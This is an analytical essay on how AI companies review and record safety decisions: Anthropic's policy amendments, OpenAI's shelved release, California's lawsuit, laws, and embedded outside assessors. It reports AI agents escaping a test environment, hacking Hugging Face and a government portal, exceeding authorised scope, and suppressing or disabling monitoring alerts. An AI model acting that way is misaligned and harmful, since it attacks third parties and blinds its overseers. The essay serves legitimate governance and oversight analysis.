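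Microsoft may have given the newspaper a false denial in good faith, because the spokesman asked the wrong people or because nobody could easily look up which model had run in which test. If the company had kept a review record for each test, with a version hash and an approver's name, it could have answered correctly within minutes. Instead, it worked out what it had done only after a public accusation and a second investigation.

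Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gave more details in a 2025 excerpt from her book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the skipped approval when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up. She also reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

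A journalist reconstructed these events, mostly from sources who had fallen out with Altman, and Altman may remember the conversation differently. If these accounts are accurate, Toner caught the error because a record existed and she asked to see it. A director who accepted the summary would have believed that three reviews had taken place. The hallway conversation is less reassuring because a board cannot rely on chance meetings with informed employees.

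### Anthropic's missed requirements

Anthropic admitted to four shortfalls, including late and weak evaluations, when it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. The late round of evaluations missed a three-month limit by three days. Anthropic had also replaced some of the tests of a model's ability to work autonomously, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

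The weak evaluations did not, for example, let the model reason in steps or choose the best of several attempts. This is arguably the most serious of the four shortfalls, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Finally, the evaluations in one area were not designed to provide a safety margin that the policy mentioned. The margin was meant to give warning before further increases in computing power could make a model dangerous. Anthropic said it could not yet make predictions precise enough for this.

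Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that judgement, though it is easy to believe for the evaluations that were three days late. Anthropic responded to three of the lapses by changing its policy. It extended the time limit for evaluations from three months to six, rewrote the ambiguous requirement about changing tests, and added a note about the margin it could not measure. For the weak evaluations, it mainly changed its practice, by starting to track the gaps.

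In three of the four cases, the company brought the rule closer to what it had already been doing. This can be sensible, since a rule that forces staff to rush an evaluation may make everyone less safe, and Anthropic said its delay had allowed better tests. But the people best placed to say that the requirement was unreasonable were also the ones who had missed it, so an outsider could accept every change and still want someone else to have made the decision.

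### The footnote on insiders

The same problem came up with more at stake in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The standard included security against people who might steal the model's weights, and a footnote listed the attackers it did not have to stop. Anthropic amended that footnote on May 14. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, but now excluded sophisticated insiders in general as well. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force.

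Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in a post on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the company classed any insider with access to systems that process model weights as sophisticated, and that outsiders could not tell what share of staff had that access. He also objected to the timing, since a company can easily meet a requirement by weakening it just before the deadline.

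Anthropic's position has some merit. It is very hard to stop an engineer who needs the weights for their job from stealing them, and a standard that claimed to do so might be false. If Anthropic had found in May that it could not meet the old wording, it could have delayed the model, broken its own policy or changed the policy openly. It changed the policy and published a redline, which was better than breaking the policy and hoping nobody would notice.

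Separation of duties is meant to guard against insiders. Anthropic may well have put in place the controls it planned in 2024, such as requiring several people to authorise access to the weights. But if a determined employee with such access defeated them, that would no longer show that the company had fallen short of its standard.

The amendment also went through a separate approver, the board. This was formally separation of duties, and there was a public record. It did not settle Greenblatt's objection, because everyone involved belonged to the company the rule was supposed to bind and knew that a release was close. A simple remedy would be a waiting period, so that an amendment loosening a rule could not apply to any model already under evaluation. The company could still correct bad rules, but it would gain nothing by doing so the week before a launch.

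### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the original pledge to pause development of more powerful models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

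Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new version. Telling when a model had crossed a danger threshold had proved much harder than it expected. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND said that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

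Anthropic also considered defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It argued that parts of the old policy had worked, notably by pushing its staff to build better filters for weapons advice. It replaced some firm commitments with public goals, regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of some of those reports. It promised to grade itself openly on the goals.

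The announcement does not mention the pause pledge, the best-known part of the old policy, so readers had to compare the two versions or rely on journalists. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the pledge was meant to limit it in advance by committing Anthropic to pause even when it would rather not.

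Critics mainly complain that a company makes a promise of this kind because it expects to be tempted later, so a promise it can withdraw when tempted is not worth much. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, was more sympathetic. He told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to handle these risks, and that the company seemed to believe it had to move into triage because safety methods were falling behind. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger might grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

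On February 10, two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the rule just as it was about to matter. Anthropic could answer that it had been complaining about this very ambiguity, and that changing a rule before breaking it is more honest than changing it afterwards.

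Probably no internal procedure could have resolved this. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both had a say, so more people were involved than in almost any other decision in these cases. They may have been right that a pause by one company would help nobody. But only someone outside the company could have held it to the promise against the judgement of all its leaders. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews, but no veto over the policy itself.

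### A release that OpenAI shelved

In at least one case, testing apparently stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved it because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

The review appears to have worked as intended. Staff tested the model and found a serious fault, and OpenAI gave up a launch that would have brought in money and attention. It did the opposite with GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the later evidence was stronger, since a tester can count how often a model exceeds its permissions, while a feeling that a model is slightly off is hard to weigh against good test scores. OpenAI may also have learned from its experience in 2025.

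The public record does not show who stopped the release. The Safety Advisory Group may have objected and the chief executive agreed, or the chief executive may have acted first. Only the former would be evidence that a separate reviewer changed the outcome.

Outside pressure is another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test that summer, and by September California was formally investigating. An executive in that position has good reasons to delay a model that exceeds its authority, whatever the advisory group says. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the review from the effect of the investigation.

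Shelving a release protects only the public, because the company can still use the model internally, where it may have access to the company's own code and monitoring systems. It can do harm there too, so staff could reasonably ask for the same standard of review before internal use as before a release.

### California's lawsuit over OpenAI's incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack led to an investigation, and on November 16, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it.

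California's most relevant allegation about record-keeping is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of these incidents to the public.

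IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and that they have not been separately confirmed as cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a website it should have left alone. OpenAI may also have found some of them only recently, while searching old logs after the July attack, and not yet had time to publish them. A fair comparison would need the date and severity of each incident, and the date OpenAI discovered it.

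OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has not identified any other incident as severe as the July attack, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). The state disagrees about severity, pointing to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

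OpenAI does not dispute either number in the statements these outlets quote, though it may do so in court. The claim that no other incident was as severe is compatible with both numbers but does not explain why the company left out the less severe ones. Minor incidents matter because they can warn of major ones. California alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped from the test environment. If a list of those earlier escapes had reached someone with the power to stop the tests, that person might have done so.

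The complaint also concerns oversight. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers said so beforehand, someone decided not to follow their advice, and a good review record would contain the advice and that person's name. If they reached this view only afterwards, the fault was a lack of foresight. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, which would have kept such advice out of the record.

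Attorney General Bonta also cites OpenAI's finding, reported in October, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. As in the old bookkeeping problem, the agents had some control over the record of their own conduct.

Investigators have also had trouble getting records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The subpoena that the state announced that autumn dates from September 30, less than seven weeks before the lawsuit, and companies often take longer than that to produce internal documents. California would presumably reply that a company with good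 incident records should be able to hand them over quickly.

The case is at an early stage, and as of late November 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on any of the claims. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

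Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Reports of the lawsuit don't make clear who approved the test environment, who reviewed it or whether anyone objected. Discovery could reveal this, but the public may never see those documents if the two sides settle early.

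### Which cases become public

These incidents reached the public by very different routes:

| Case | Who made the change or ran the test | Whose approval it needed | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | An unnamed employee | Not stated | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Not stated | xAI's code reviewers | Users saw the replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Users saw the replies |
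| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI, no person named | OpenAI, no person named | Users saw the replies |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | Joint safety board | A former OpenAI employee |
| Anthropic's policy amendments | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Anthropic published them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI, no person named | Chief executive or designee | A newspaper report |
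| OpenAI's lost-control incidents | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's disclosures and a lawsuit |

Users found the problems with Grok and GPT-4o because those models behaved oddly in front of millions of people. They would be much less likely to notice a loosened filter for weapons advice, because most people never ask for such advice and the few who got it would have little reason to report it. The list therefore probably overstates the share of failures that are strange or embarrassing and understates the share that are dangerous but rarely noticed or reported.

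Successful reviews are even harder to see. If a colleague rejects a prompt change, users notice nothing and journalists have no reason to ask about it. Suppose reviewers stop 90 of every 100 bad changes, and outsiders hear about 5 of the 10 that get through but only 1 of the 90 that were stopped. The public would then know of six cases, five of them failures, and might conclude that review almost never works. GPT-6.1 Astra became known mainly because OpenAI had already planned a public launch.

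Selection also distorts comparisons between companies, because a developer that publishes its small failures tends to look worse than one that keeps them private. Anthropic has four missed requirements on this list because it published them, while a company that had missed forty and published none would not appear. Outside assessors working inside the companies could correct for this if they counted the changes that reviewers stopped as well as those they missed.

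## Legal duties, audits and outside assessors

If a company doesn't keep records and let outsiders see them, outsiders can't count the changes its reviewers stopped. Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves whether to do either. New laws require large developers to keep some records and describe how they manage safety, but one person may still write and approve the same safety policy in the European Union, California and New York.

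### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 17 requires the provider of such a system to have procedures for managing changes, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. It does not require different people to write, review and approve a change, so a company could arguably comply by naming one product manager to do all three for every change and documenting this.

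Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are meant to show how the system behaved in use, so they might record that a filter let a message through but not who had raised the filter's threshold.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so these articles will not cover many of the system prompts and filters that AI companies change every week.

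The Act contains one real two-person rule. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no similar rule for changes to the system itself.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its eighth commitment covers how they allocate responsibility for severe risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing its risk management, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can use employees or outsiders for this work. The board should therefore receive a second opinion, but nobody has to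 obtain one before a particular prompt or model goes live.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe their internal governance, review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify who must approve a change, so a chief executive could loosen the framework alone, as long as the company published the new text and a reason for the change.

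The law is stricter about complaints. Large developers must give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This is close to a recusal rule, though the law would not have stopped that person from approving the disputed decision.

California also requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but does not require developers to use any. OpenAI says in the framework it wrote for these laws that it "may" seek outside input. It promises to assess the framework's adequacy at least once a year, based on factors that its legal department considers. The legal department also runs the process for changing the framework, so it would partly be reviewing its own work.

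A company that faces penalties for breaking its published promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called this framework weaker and said it had no binding rules on internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, because the threat of penalties gives a company good reason to keep its more ambitious goals out of the legal document. But an auditor who checks only that document would then miss breaches of the stricter one.

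New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by introducing annual independent audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only that a framework exists and that the company updated it on time will not learn whether anyone overruled the safety team, or who did.

In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that its new outside assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

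### What other industries' standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to assign responsibilities and run internal audits with impartial auditors. Outside firms can certify that an organisation complies. The standard does not require different people to write and approve a safety policy.

The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 lists separation of conflicting duties among its controls. OpenAI says it is certified to this standard and that its approach to safety draws on ISO 42001. An outsider can therefore be somewhat more confident about who can access OpenAI's model weights than about who can change the rules for releasing a model.

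In 2011, US bank regulators called for "effective challenge" of the models banks use, for example, to estimate whether borrowers will repay. Their guidance def​ined this as criticism from informed, objective people who can get the model changed. These critics need the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence.

The third condition is easy to neglect. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off in 2025 lacked the influence to delay its launch. They were competent, and nothing suggests they had a reason to hide their opinion. An auditor who asked only whether qualified people had reviewed the model would have found nothing wrong.

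### Three lines and an internal auditor

Many large companies organise these roles with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The first line is the staff who create a risk and manage it day to day. The second line advises them, monitors the risk and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

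At an AI company, the product team that runs a weapons filter would be the first line. A safety team that sets limits on the filter and can object to a new threshold would be the second. An internal auditor would later pick some threshold changes, check whether the safety team really examined them, and report any it had not examined to the board. The auditor should not approve changes, because they would then be auditing their own decisions.

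Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt the model. He argued that it could expose risks nobody was managing, make existing safeguards work better and help boards supervise executives. In 2024, he argued specifically for internal audit. Gomez and colleagues note that he also foresaw problems: audits could slow down releases, few auditors understand advanced AI, and auditors would find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders.

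Gomez and colleagues propose that an internal auditor could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including release decisions and overrides. They judge that audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but cost the most and go out of date fastest. They consider audits of governance cheaper, less disruptive to releases and slower to go out of date. These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurement, since AI companies have little experience with such audits.

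Companies have mostly started with outside tests of particular models, which is a little surprising if governance audits really are the cheapest. Gomez and colleagues found many such tests but little evidence that anyone checked compliance with safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) fits this pattern, describing outside assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. One likely reason is that a company can fix a weakness in a model before launch and take some credit, whereas a finding that the chief executive ignored advice would only embarrass the company.

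Audit frequency is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit would then cover about three releases, and could report on the first almost a year after it came out. Such an audit can still reveal a habit of skipping reviews, but not in time to stop any particular release. Gomez and colleagues therefore also consider quarterly, continuous and one-off audits.

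They favour a mixed team under an internal chief audit executive, who could bring in specialists and give them only the secret information they need. But the chief audit executive would still be an employee and would need protection from dismissal by the people being audited. Reporting directly to the board helps if the directors read the reports and are willing to act on them.

### Proposals for outside audits

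In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outside auditors should examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, instead of testing one model at a time. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would study the models, interview staff and read governance records.

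The proposal grades audits by how much auditors depend on what the company tells them. At the first of four levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on it and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend the most advanced developers adopt soon, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

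To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed. For example, an audit that relied on a filter threshold of 0.80 would no longer count once the company raised the threshold to 0.90.

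Several of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies and might get more work or influence if governments adopted the proposal. This strengthens the case for having somebody check the auditors. It is no reason to reject the argument, though, since few other people have tried to do these audits.

In a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society responded, and 98% of them agreed that companies building very advanced AI should have third parties audit their models. The statement they agreed with was general, however, and the hard questions since then have been who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see and publish.

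Ratings are the least intrusive kind of outside check, because they rely mostly on public documents. No company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The index's governance section covers matters such as legal structure and whistleblower protection. SaferAI, which also rates developers, looks more directly at separation of duties, including how a company makes decisions, who challenges them and whether anyone audits the result. A good score on either rating is evidence that a company has published good rules, but it doesn't establish that staff follow them.

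### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let outsiders check more than its published rules require. The company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that the public version leaves out such information.

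Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must have no close personal relationships there. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer could easily make their decision before a review on this timetable arrives. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

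METR's reviews began before these rules. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined and agreed with Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the public was missing anything important. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) assessed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version that Anthropic sent three weeks later.

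The third review was much more critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

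METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic then prepared a revised version, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence in that version still did not adequately support the conclusion.

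SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the same Risk Report. By October 2026 it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The Trust had not used its power to request a review by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It may not have needed to while Anthropic was arranging reviews voluntarily. The Trust gained the power to approve reviewers only in April 2026, after the first two METR reviews.

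Anthropic also commits in its policy to a roughly annual third-party check on whether it followed its main procedures. It does not commit to publishing the results, and the policy's changelog, which runs to July 2026, lists no results. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the policy whether a check has taken place. Even a one-page public summary would show that it had.

### Checking the procedure or the decision

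Anthropic says the annual check will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". METR, by contrast, asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic may have followed every required step for the February report, in which case an auditor checking only those steps would have passed it without noticing that the survey was too small.

Earlier incidents show that the two kinds of audit can reach very different conclusions. In 2024, Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late, which broke its rules but probably harmed no one. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update was a bad decision, but it broke no rule that OpenAI has acknowledged. An auditor who checked only procedure would have criticised Anthropic and cleared OpenAI. An expert could have questioned OpenAI's reasoning before the update's effects were known.

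Procedural audits still have advantages. An ordinary auditor can check hundreds of prompt changes for missing approvals, while only a few people can judge a company's case that its model will not sabotage research. Procedural audits can also find things that experts reading a finished report might miss, such as an objection that disappeared or an emergency change that nobody reviewed afterwards. A company could check the approvals for all its changes and ask experts to examine the reasoning behind a few chosen at random.

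Neither kind of audit is likely to find a danger that the company has not thought of. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not run for nearly a year, until April 2026, on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer could have found the problem in the usual records.

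The Next Web reports that Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing by others. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic then raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

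The February report had not considered the feedback platforms. Reviewers who checked only its written argument could have approved every sentence about the filters without learning that 50,000 people could avoid them. To find this kind of gap, an assessor has to look around inside the company, talk to the engineers and test the live systems.

### Working inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR more direct access to private information, and more control over what it wrote, than in earlier assessments, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

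After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, three outside researchers spent six days in total investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six days may be long enough to reconstruct one attack but too short to learn how a company usually makes decisions.

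METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on the premises. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it had fixed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing.

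In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the risk of misbehaving models. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

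METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they hide. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

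Only METR has this much freedom at Anthropic. The company has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with four assessors. Their terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Staff it can question | Publication |
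|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Staff generally, except on a few subjects | No company veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Not stated | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Staff OpenAI has approved; others once OpenAI is involved | Two reports, after redactions |
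| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Staff OpenAI has approved | After redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI projects could well find important faults in OpenAI's models. For example, METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce comes closest, with a follow-up that it and OpenAI intend to hold in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

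Apollo's rules for interviews could make it hard to report problems that staff mention. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. These rules reasonably protect OpenAI from published rumours, but they also give the company considerable control over evidence from its own employees.

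Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that independent evidence will be harder to find because none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager may therefore stay silent.

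Anthropic's August report suggests that access to internal messages can add a lot to an assessment. The company gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising a risk rating, which the public probably would not have learned otherwise. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model's review of its own maker is hardly independent, but a human assessor with the same access might have found the same things.

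OpenAI replied to its critics that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

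Caution is legitimate because an assessor who works at several AI companies could carry one company's secrets to another, even by accident, and an unreleased model's design may be worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's four assessors also have different specialities, so they may notice faults that one generalist team would miss. If the first projects go well, OpenAI may find it easier to trust outsiders with more.

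Still, what OpenAI has offered falls well short of "employee-like access", the phrase Altman used in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from that promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The published terms support their main point, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their old employer harshly. Zvi adds that OpenAI apparently fired them for improperly sharing information during outside safety work, which could make their former colleagues more reluctant to speak to assessors, whether or not the firings were fair.

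Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. In November 2026, METR published a separate analysis of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, after about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was a major cause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Readers therefore had to trust METR on the details.

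In both programmes, the company picks its assessors. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it the access and free model use it needs for its research. An assessor may soften its criticism to keep such access, although METR's harsh review of the February report suggests that it has not done so consistently. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the idea, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

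If METR, a small organisation, checks Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors, any kind of failure it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at all of them. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning assessors and rotating them between companies, which would also stop a developer from choosing the assessors most likely to approve of its work.
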